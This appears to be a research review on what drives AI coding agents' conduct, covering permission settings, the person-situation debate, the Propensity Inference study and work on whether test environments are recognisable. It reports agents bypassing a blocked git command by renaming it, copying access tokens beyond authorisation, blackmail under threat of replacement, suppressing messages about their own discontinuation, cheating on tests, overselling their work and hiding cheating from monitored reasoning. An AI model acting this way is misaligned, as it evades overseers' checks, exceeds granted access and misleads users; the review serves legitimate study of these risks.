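Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their clarification rate was so much lower than Anthropic's.

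The two studies cover different users and periods, and may define a clarifying question differently. Anthropic used Claude to classify the stops, and common reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%) and gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), which another study might not count as asking for clarification.

Some of the stops also depend directly on the agent's permissions. Claude stopped to request missing credentials or access in 12% of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11%. An owner who supplied the credentials and approved the actions in advance could prevent many of these stops without changing the model.

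The length of the agent's turns is another measure of autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only reason. Anthropic lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product as other possible reasons. After mid-January the longest turns shortened somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users used the agent differently.

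The same model might therefore stop after two minutes for a cautious user on a plan that requires approval, but work for an hour for someone who has approved everything in advance.

### What developers report from their own use

Model developers can also study their own staff's sessions, which outsiders can't see. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) quotes three cards from 2026 that describe overreach.

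Moonshot AI reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a small problem or an unclear request. The suspected cause is training on long tasks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rare attempts to get round restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. In one case, a check blocked the version-control command `git`, and the model gave the command another name to get past it. OpenAI says that, to keep a task running, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, it copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

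Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by running monitors over large amounts of internal use. Their reports are therefore good evidence that overreach happens in real work, but the quoted passages don't include rates, and a monitor detects only what it was designed to detect. Readers can't use the three descriptions to rank the models, because the companies had different users, tools and reporting standards.

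### Users choose the model, permissions and task together

Transluce found overselling in 62.2% of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of those with Claude Opus 4.7. It warns against comparing these rates, because people give different models different work. The rates also come from only 37 Haiku sessions and 46 Opus sessions. Tang and colleagues didn't compare models. The SpecStory exports don't record which model was used, and nearly all the labelled responses in their SWE-chat sessions came from Claude models.

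Comparisons between permission settings can also mislead if users choose different settings for different jobs. For example, an agent might overstep in 2% of small jobs and 10% of large ones, whatever its permission setting. If users prefer automatic approval for large jobs, these might make up 80% of the auto-approved sessions and 20% of the others. The agent would then overstep in 8.4% of auto-approved sessions and 3.6% of the others, even though the setting has no effect on it. A different mix of jobs could hide a real effect.

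The setting can also affect which problems researchers find. A user who checks every action may refuse a bad one before it happens. If the user approves everything, they may not notice the bad action, and a study based on complaints will then miss it.

The share of agent-written code that people keep is similarly ambiguous. In SWE-chat, 65.0% of the agent's code survived into the saved version when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when the person wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues note that the code in the first case may have suited the task better, or users may have looked at it less carefully.

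Problems also cluster within projects. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The code, instruction files and tools may stay the same between sessions, and any of them could cause the clustering. But the developer is usually the same too, and some developers complain more than others. Broad sampling would at least keep a few people from dominating the results. A later study by Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or fewer than two per person on average.

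### Comparing versions of the same session

One could compare an agent's behaviour before and after a user turns on automatic approval in the middle of a session. This keeps the user and the project the same, but the user may have turned it on because they had just watched the agent do well, or because they had reached a tedious part of the job where little can go wrong.

Researchers could compare permission settings more fairly by restarting many copies of a session from the same step, with the same files, and assigning each copy a setting at random. The copies would need safe replacements for outside services, so that an agent could try to deploy code without affecting real customers. The people or models judging the results shouldn't know which setting each copy had.

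Public logs rarely contain enough to do this. Tang and colleagues recommend recording snapshots of the project alongside the conversation. In Lim and Neo's partial substitute, three models continue the same 100 real sessions while another model writes the user's messages and the tool results. Each model therefore starts from the same history, and researchers could use the same design to compare permission settings.

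The user's next message is especially hard to reproduce, because the real user was replying to what the original agent had done. Researchers can end each copy of the session before that message, but then they miss anything the agent would do later. If a model plays the user instead, the results depend partly on how well it imitates a person.

The company behind a product could avoid simulation by randomly assigning permission settings to new sessions, with the users' consent. Some users would change the setting back. Their sessions should still count under the assigned setting, because leaving them out would bring back the problem of users choosing their own permissions.

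## How much circumstances, stated goals and training each explain

Researchers can't tell from logs of real sessions how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its surroundings, because users choose the model, the permissions and the task together. Psychologists had a similar difficulty with people, and argued for more than two decades over whether character or situation has more influence on what a person does.

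### The person-situation debate

The argument grew after Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment* in 1968. He had reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality questionnaires with another measure of their behaviour. The correlation was usually between 0.20 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mischel (2009) recalled that researchers were already starting to see how disappointing their results were. He thought the book upset them because it suggested that their assumptions about personality, not just their methods, were wrong.

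A low correlation between personality and behaviour doesn't show that situations matter more, as some psychologists concluded, because situations might predict behaviour no better. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed the results of several famous experiments on the power of situations as correlations. People were less likely to help someone in distress when they were in a hurry (−0.39) or had more bystanders around them (−0.38). In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people were more likely to obey an authority figure who was close by (0.36). These effects were about as strong as the supposedly weak effects of personality. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder, adds that a later review of experiments in social psychology found an average effect of 0.21.

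Psychology now has a "broad consensus" that person and situation are both essential to understanding behaviour (*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*). Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, returns to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula, $B = f(P, S)$, in which behaviour is a function of the person and the situation. He considers it a misuse of the formula to divide the variance in behaviour between the two and declare a winner, because they don't compete for a fixed amount of influence.

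Part of the confusion came from two meanings of "consistent". Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. Behaviour can therefore change a lot between situations while the differences between people remain. Similarly, a model could be more cautious than other models with every set of tools and still be much less cautious with some tools than with others.

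People also differ in how they respond to the same change. When provoked, one person may get more aggressive while another goes quiet. Psychologists call this a person-by-situation interaction. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reports that these interactions are often very large, including for anxiety, leadership and task performance.

### Why a share depends on the sample

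A statement such as "the situation explains 60% of behaviour" describes a particular set of people and situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models overstep at these rates in three settings:

| | No obstacle | Minor obstacle | Serious obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Model B is always 10 points worse than Model A. A researcher who tests only the first two settings finds that the settings also differ by 10 points, so models and settings each account for half of the variance. If the researcher replaces the minor obstacle with the serious one, the gap between settings grows to 30 points while the gap between models stays at 10. Variance depends on the square of the gap, so the settings now account for $30^2/(30^2 + 10^2) = 90\%$ of it.

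Extreme settings can remove the differences in how models behave. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* gives the example of a provocation so strong that everyone reacts aggressively, or so weak that nobody does. A fully enforced permission has the same effect on the agent action it blocks. If no model can delete a file, the models' different tendencies to delete it explain none of the variation in deletions. The share of behaviour that permissions seem to explain therefore depends on how many such limits an experiment includes, ranging from none when there are no limits to almost all when there are many.

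### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the largest attempt to measure such effects in language models. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 628,653 runs across 11 simulated environments. They registered their main questions and methods in advance.

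Each environment gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning something it did on its own that violated norms or people's intentions. In one, a model choosing which workplace messages a chief executive should see could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the model. In another, a model reviewing security alerts could fail to escalate an incident in which an AI had copied itself out of the company's systems. A judge model checked each run for the relevant behaviour.

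The researchers varied 12 factors independently, drawing a random value for each in every run. They called six of them "strategic" because these should matter to an agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals. The other six were "non-strategic", such as the date on which the scenario was set.

The analysis uses a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ of unsanctioned behaviour from the factors:

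$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \cdots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the values of the factors in a given run, each $c$ is the fitted effect of one of those values, and $b$ sets the baseline. If changing a factor doubles the odds, the odds ratio is 2:1. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, which is 2 runs in 11, or about 18%. Doubling the odds also raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 50% to about 67%.

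Comparing effects by their odds ratios avoids treating a rise from 1% to 5% as equal to a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are four percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour about five times as common.

### Dividing up the explained part

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the regression four times for each model, with the strategic factors only, the non-strategic factors only, all 12, and none. They measured each fit by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression gives more probability to what actually happened. Let $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$ be the improvements over the fit with no factors from adding the strategic ones, the non-strategic ones and all of them. The strategic share is

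$$\frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'}.$$

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors' share is then $(60 - 50 + 100)/200 = 0.55$. The formula averages two ways of crediting them. They add 60 if they are counted first and $100 - 50 = 50$ if they are counted after the others, so the average is 55 out of 100. Averaging solves the problem of order that came up with the question tool and the "ask me if you're unsure" sentence, but only by convention.

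The strategic share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The researchers say these numbers are hard to interpret, and there are several reasons to be careful with them.

The share covers only what the 12 factors explain. For a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers estimated the maximum share of the behaviour that any rule based on the set-up could predict. A fuller regression, which included details specific to each environment, captured roughly half of that maximum on average, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less.

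The share also depends on how often each value appeared. The system prompt contained a goal in 89% of runs. A two-valued factor contributes variance in proportion to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of runs with one of the values. This product is about 0.10 for an 89–11 split and 0.25 for an even one. With an even split, the goal instruction would have explained roughly two and a half times as much variation, even if its effect on the model was the same. The researchers sampled some other factors unevenly too, so it isn't obvious whether the overall share would have risen or fallen.

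The strategic share differed greatly between environments. Two scenarios, one about buying computer chips and one about workplace messages, had similar themes and structures but gave extremely different results.

### Which factors mattered

The effects of individual factors are easier to use than the overall share. The third column of this table sorts the factors by whether they concern the model's stated goal, other instructions or its circumstances, which is not how the study grouped them:

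| Factor | Study's group | Concerns | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the system prompt | Strategic | Stated goal | Among the largest |
| Conflict between the model's goal and people's goals | Strategic | Goal and circumstances | Among the largest |
| Threat to replace or restrict the AI | Strategic | Circumstances | Less consistent |
| Human review of the model's actions | Strategic | Circumstances | Weak and inconsistent |
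| Whether the action would work | Strategic | Circumstances | Small |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Strategic | Circumstances | Less consistent |
| Instruction not to act against people's wishes | Non-strategic | Instructions | Among the largest |
| Instruction to act alone or consult people | Non-strategic | Instructions | Among the largest |
| Instruction on how to reason | Non-strategic | Instructions | Fairly consistent |
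| Amount of irrelevant content | Non-strategic | Circumstances | Varies by developer |
| Date | Non-strategic | Circumstances | No consistent direction |
| Label for the reasoning section | Non-strategic | Instructions | Very small |

The strategic factors include threats and oversight as well as stated goals, and two of the most influential instructions are among the non-strategic factors. The even split between the two groups is therefore not an even split between goals and surroundings. The study also didn't vary tools or permissions, so we can't tell from it whether a question tool or a read-only file would matter more than a change of goal.

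Goal instructions and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects. When they clearly changed a model's rate of unsanctioned behaviour in a particular environment, they raised it 92% of the time. But for the more capable models, much of the effect came from one scenario, in which a company has decided which computer chips to buy and a user asks the assistant to email a colleague with ethical objections and propose a discussion before the order goes out. In some runs, the system prompt includes an instruction to support decisions that maximise business value. The recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email, which the study counted as unsanctioned because the user was busy and time was short.

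In this scenario, the assistant had two conflicting instructions and asked which one to follow, which many owners would be happy with. When the researchers left out this scenario and three others in which the "unsanctioned" action was arguably reasonable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The effects of most other factors stayed about the same.

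Whether the action would work made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They also say that their hints about consequences were often subtle, whereas whole paragraphs discussed the threats and conflicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped with the job. There, the benefit was part of the agent's task, so it was harder to overlook. A model might be quite sensitive to consequences it has noticed.

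### Contrived scenarios and missing controls

The institute's study builds on *Agentic misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, models learned that an employee was having an affair, and some blackmailed him over it when they faced replacement. The researchers also ran ablations, removing one feature of a scenario to see whether the behaviour changed. They varied the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and the threat to the model. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, who adapted three of their environments from this work, both studies found that conflicts and threats increase unwanted behaviour.

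Ablations are better evidence than a single striking transcript. But if researchers have rewritten a scenario until a model misbehaves, removing almost anything may make the behaviour less common. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to the model but produces no blackmail, and researchers revise the other details a dozen times until it does. They have tuned those details to work in combination with the threat, so removing the threat will probably lower the rate of blackmail even if the model has no particular concern for its own survival. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

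*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a broader critique. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers had reported impressive feats, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded all of another chimpanzee's interactions with his trainers and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted him with the right signs. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as having beliefs and intentions that the results don't support.

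They object that the blackmail scenario, as its designers acknowledged, put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to meet its goal. The scenario shows that a model can behave this way but is little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. They also propose a useful kind of control. If a model wavers between finishing some maths problems and obeying an order to shut down, a researcher could tell it to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, it is responding to contradictory instructions and not to a threat to its survival.

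*Propensity Inference* answers part of this critique. It compares rates across conditions instead of reporting examples, and it tests each factor in several environments. When the researchers revised an environment to make unsanctioned behaviour more common, they tested the changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors to avoid tuning it to one condition. This makes the comparisons between factors more credible. The study is not an independent response to the critique, though, because both came from the UK AI Security Institute and conversations with Summerfield helped shape the study.

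Other parts of the critique still apply. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, and had to rewrite some of them substantially. The results may not hold in ordinary work, and some of the Claude models often wrote that they suspected a test. The study also doesn't supply the missing theory. The researchers say they didn't manage to give an explicit account of how the models make decisions, so their data can't show whether a model that suppressed a message was protecting itself, following its instructions or playing a part in a story.

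### Training as the third term

The regression gave every combination of model and environment its own baseline, $b$. Differences between models therefore don't count towards the share of either group of factors, and neither do differences between whole scenarios. But the study's published counts show that both are large. Each run drew its conditions from the same distribution, so the models in each column faced the same circumstances on average:

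| Model | Corporate email (one of three versions) | Email about chips | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78% | 7% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in ten of the 11 environments. In the other, the security review, it failed to flag a wrong automated decision in 30% of runs. Testing it only in the other ten environments would have missed this failure. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved far better than Opus 4.1 in the corporate email scenario but showed the tested behaviour twice as often in the scenario about chips, where that behaviour may have been harmless. Psychologists have found this kind of interaction in people. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive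 Responses*, concluded from 3,512 reports by 42 people that consistency depended on the people, situations and responses involved.

In the same figures, the shares attributed to training and circumstances depend heavily on which models are compared. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the two email scenarios, the difference between models accounts for nearly half the variance in the four rates, the difference between scenarios for about a fifth, and their interaction for the rest. That result favours training as the explanation. If Claude Haiku 4.5 replaces Opus 4.5, the difference between scenarios accounts for nearly four fifths, which favours circumstances.

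Describing the differences between models as "training" is also imprecise, because the models differ in size and ability as well. In an environment where the model had to review transcripts for cheating and decide whether a deployment should go ahead, Llama 3.3 70B gave the wrong recommendation in almost every run. Many models didn't read all the transcripts, so this probably reflects competence more than a willingness to hide problems. But capability can't explain all the differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro is capable enough to follow the corporate email scenario, and capable models in *The Troy Moment* also responded differently to the same false claim of permission.

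Training also affects how a model responds to its surroundings. When an environment contained more irrelevant material, Anthropic's models took more unsanctioned actions and Meta's took fewer, while Google's hardly changed. Testing only Anthropic's models or only Meta's would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the effect of irrelevant material.

### Habits from the training harness

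Training and surroundings are also hard to separate because developers can train a model inside a harness. If a model practises thousands of repairs with the same editor, error format and rule for ending a run, it may learn habits that suit that harness. In the formula for an agent's next action, the parameters $\theta$ would then partly reflect earlier versions of $d$, $A$ and $E$. A habit such as rerunning the tests after every edit could come from surroundings that the agent is no longer in.

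There is little direct evidence about how strong such habits are. Some researchers suspect that models have learned to act differently when they see the label "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", because it appears in so many published alignment tests. When *Propensity Inference* told models to put this label around their reasoning, it had a small but detectable effect on unsanctioned behaviour in the most capable quarter of the models. Summerfield and colleagues describe models that apparently learned to leave signs of cheating out of their written reasoning when it was monitored to prevent cheating. If so, monitoring during training affected what the models wrote later.

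Differences between products such as Claude Code and Codex are hard to explain because each company can adapt its model and harness to each other. When the two products behave differently, the cause could be the model, the harness or the fit between them. Running each model in the other company's harness would help separate these causes, but a model might do badly there only because the tools are unfamiliar.

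A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in a harness with a tool for asking questions and one in a harness without it, then test each copy in both. If the copy trained with the tool asks more questions in both harnesses, for example by putting them in its closing message when there is no tool, the habit comes from training. If both copies ask only when the tool is present, the test harness explains the difference. If only the copy trained with the tool uses it, the behaviour depends on both training and the test harness and can't be credited to either alone.

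Even in the first case, the surroundings matter, but they had their effect earlier, during training. An owner can't undo that effect by switching a setting, though the developer could change the training harness for the next model. Researchers can still vary the training and deployment harnesses independently, so this doesn't revive the objection that the social and the material are inseparable.

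### Testing the strong claim

*Propensity Inference* found that a goal in the system prompt was among the most influential factors, while several features of the surroundings had little effect. These results don't in general support the strong claim that an agent's surroundings matter more than its stated goals. But the study left out the tools, permissions and feedback that the claim is mostly about.

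One can follow Funder and Ozer and put results from other experiments on a common scale. These odds ratios use published counts where they are available and rounded percentages otherwise:

| Change | What changed | Rate of unwanted behaviour | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked (*Instrumental Choices*) | Surroundings | 1.9% → 17.6% | 11, up |
| Abort option added, GPT-5 (*ImpossibleBench*) | Surroundings | 54% → 9% | 12, down |
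| Several submissions allowed (*ImpossibleBench*) | Surroundings | 33% → 38% | 1.2, up |
| Strict instructions, GPT-5 on SWE-bench (*ImpossibleBench*) | Instructions | 66% → 54% | 1.7, down |
| Strict instructions, GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench (*ImpossibleBench*) | Instructions | 92% → 1% | Over 1,000, down |
| Sentence against special cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (*Truthgate*) | Instructions | 37% → 2% | 34, down |
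| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5, corporate email (*Propensity Inference*) | Model | 78% → 6% | 54, down |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5, email about chips (*Propensity Inference*) | Model | 7% → 14% | 2.1, up |

The ranges overlap too much to rank surroundings, instructions and models. The same strict instructions had a small effect on one set of tasks and a very large one on another, although the figure of over 1,000 depends on GPT-5 cheating on about one task out of 103. Replacing one model with its successor reduced the behaviour in one environment and increased it in another. The table is also biased towards striking results, much like the classic experiments that Funder and Ozer reanalysed.

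None of the changes in the table gave the agent a different job, so the strong claim is defensible only in a narrower form. When the job stays the same, changing what an agent can do after it gets stuck may affect its conduct as much as a direct instruction does. The follow-up to *Instrumental Choices* comes closest to comparing the two directly. It tested two models and three jobs, and the reporting tool only matched the written instructions.

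The design of *Propensity Inference* would suit a proper test. Researchers could independently vary the wording of the goal, the rules of conduct, the question tool, the write protection and the error messages, and use models from several developers. They should report an odds ratio for each change and each model instead of one overall share. An owner choosing between adding an instruction and making a folder read-only needs to know how each would affect the model they use, and an average over 23 models could easily be wrong for that model.

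## Whether test environments show how an agent behaves in deployment

Nearly all the experiments on agents' behaviour so far took place in environments that researchers built, and in *Propensity Inference* some of the Claude models often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. An agent's owner wants to know what it will do in her own project, with her tools and files. Researchers who ask whether a test can predict this usually discuss its "realism", but that word covers two different properties.

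A test may not show how an agent behaves in deployment if the model can tell the two apart, because the model may behave better than it would with nobody checking. The test also has to include the situations that come up in deployment, such as a locked file, an expired credential or a user who doesn't reply. No model might be able to tell a faithful copy of a routine session from the real thing, but that copy wouldn't show how an agent handles a locked file unless it contained one.

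Both properties affect a predicted rate of misconduct. Let $s$ stand for a situation, $f(s)$ for the share of real jobs in which it comes up, and $p(s)$ for the probability that the agent misbehaves there. If each job counts under one situation, the overall rate in deployment is

$$r = \sum_s f(s)\,p(s).$$

In an invented example, an agent meets a locked file in 1 of every 200 jobs ($f$) and bypasses the lock in 90% of those cases ($p$), so it bypasses a lock in 0.45% of all jobs. A test in which every job has a locked file should give 90%, which is the correct value of $p$. If the model recognises the test and behaves better, the test may give 50% instead. Logs of real sessions can be used to estimate $f$, but they can't correct a wrong estimate of $p$.

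### Why the two properties conflict

Much of the research on whether models recognise tests uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario, called a seed, and writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the result of every tool call. The model under test, the target, responds to these, and a third model judges the transcript. The auditor therefore takes the place of the environment, and a file that the target opens may exist only as text the auditor made up.

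Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between environmental cues and task cues that can make an agent suspect it is being tested. Contradictory tool results are an environmental cue, and an auditor can avoid them. Contradictory goals and unusual access to sensitive information are task cues, and removing them may leave the evaluator without the test they wanted.

Anthropic rewrote many of Petri's seed scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because some models never noticed the opportunity for misconduct, which the new scenarios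 introduced later and surrounded with routine material. The revised tests were harder to recognise, but they no longer reliably put models in the situation they were meant to examine.

### Sorting the differences between test and deployment

Robotics has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a robot that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose using the same framework for language-model agents. For a policy $\pi$, they define the gap as

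$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is the policy's score on some measure in simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in reality. They trace the gap to four elements of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice: what the agent observes, what actions it has, how the world changes after an action, and what reward it gets.

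Their examples concern performance. The last column of this table adds hypothetical examples that concern conduct:

| Element | Example from Liu and colleagues | Example for conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Real users make typos and write in many languages | The test's codebase is suspiciously tidy |
| Actions | Real tool sets contain similar, overlapping tools | The deployed agent also has a key to the production database |
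| Transitions | Real tools time out or return partial data | The test's question tool always gets an answer, while real users are sometimes away |
| Rewards | Real work has costs and delays that a benchmark ignores | The test scores only the repair, while the owner also cares about a skipped review |

The first three elements correspond to the text the model reads, its access $A$ and the environment's response $E_A$ in the formula for an agent's run. The formula has no symbol for reward, because a deployed agent's parameters no longer change in response to a score. The nearest equivalent is whatever counts as success.

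Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with a study of tool calls in several languages. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

Poorer performance can also lead to worse conduct. An agent whose calls fail more often gets stuck more often, and in *Instrumental Choices* agents took far more forbidden shortcuts once the official route was blocked. A test with only English requests might therefore underestimate how often an agent overreaches when serving Chinese-speaking users, even if the model is equally inclined to overreach in both languages. Nobody seems to have checked this.

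Robotics engineers often respond to such gaps with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's conditions so that the policy works across many of them. Liu and colleagues suggest doing the same for agents, for example by adding random timeouts or decoy tools, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether this would improve predictions. In tests of conduct, such variation would at least show whether a model's rate of overreach changes a lot when a tool fails.

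### How to measure whether a model can tell

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model says, in its answers or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat this as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The bound is especially loose when the judge can't read the model's reasoning. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always showed readable reasoning, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes showed none. GPT-5.5 seldom said it might be in a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

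Another measure is the realism win rate, which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used for coding agents. A judge model reads a test transcript and a real one, knows that one of them comes from a test, and ranks them by realism. The researchers repeat this with $N$ real transcripts and calculate

$$W = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic}}{N}.$$

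If a test transcript beats 8 of 25 real ones, its win rate is 0.32. A judge that could only guess would average 0.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this kind of measurement closer to an upper bound on awareness. The judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test, can compare them, and has read how the session ends. A model partway through a task has none of these advantages. But the bound isn't strict. A weak judge may miss cues that a stronger target model would notice, and a judge may also choose correctly because of a feature such as transcript length, which wouldn't make a working model suspicious.

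Kissane and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). It sometimes very confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests. Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem, because a judge that tends to label everything a test still has to rank one transcript as more realistic than the other.

### Why win rates from different studies aren't comparable

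In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, the same auditor tested three models using the same set of seeds, and each model then judged its own audits. With ordinary Petri audits, the win rate (how often the judge picked the fake as the real session) was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku's rate was probably higher mainly because it is a worse judge, not because its audits were much more realistic.

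A test's realism score also depends on which real transcripts it is compared with. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another. It tended to mistake harmful conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, for tests, and to judge ordinary coding sessions to be real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A test about misconduct will therefore probably score lower when compared with routine coding sessions than with a collection that includes some strange and harmful transcripts.

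These are the main results of three attempts to make tests harder to recognise:

| Change to the test | Judge | Real transcripts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and codebases (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One researcher's Claude Code sessions | 4.6% → 32.8% |
| Real harness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | WildChat and Claude Code transcripts | 9% → 21% |
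| Continued real sessions instead of invented ones (Lim and Neo) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 sessions from SWE-chat | 29% → 42% |

The two figures in each row can be compared with each other, but not with those in other rows. In Lim and Neo's study, even the genuine sessions scored only 43%, so a test could not be expected to score much above 42%. The 32.8% in the first row can't be judged this way, because the study in that row doesn't give a score for genuine sessions with the same judge and transcripts.

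### Real prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In each of their five main scenarios, a user asks for a repair and forbids changes to the tests, but no repair can pass one of those tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the auditor and the target. With the library, the judge flagged transcripts as too clean much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

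Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. It may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but each version had only 50 audits, so if the true rate were near half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way. The judge could also identify the test in about two thirds of comparisons. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain about its situation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were again wide.

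The cheating rate in these audits measures how often a persistent auditor can get the model to cheat, which is higher than how often the model cheats on a single request. The auditor's seed instructions were to try different phrasings if the target behaved well, and to stop once it had cheated. If every phrasing had an independent 20% chance of producing a cheat, an auditor with five phrasings would succeed 67% of the time.

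This dependence on the auditor may explain a contrary result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) also gave auditors a real codebase and had judges score the target's cheating from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for Grok 4.5 as the target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already below 2, so they could not fall much.

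Slater and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Kissane and colleagues' scenarios and library. When they scored cheating from 1 to 10, it fell clearly in three of the four pairings of auditor and target. The drop wasn't significant with the earlier study's yes-or-no scoring. The studies may therefore disagree partly because yes-or-no scoring doesn't capture differences of degree.

Cheating may fall when an audit uses a real codebase for either of two reasons. The codebase may limit the auditor to a scenario that is less likely to provoke cheating, which makes the audit worse at finding misconduct. Or the target may cheat less when the work looks real, which makes the audit more accurate. Slater and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In their main experiment, cheating fell in the same pairings in which judges rated the scenarios as more realistic, but both explanations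 would predict that. An experimenter could separate them by writing the user's messages in advance and changing only the codebase behind them.

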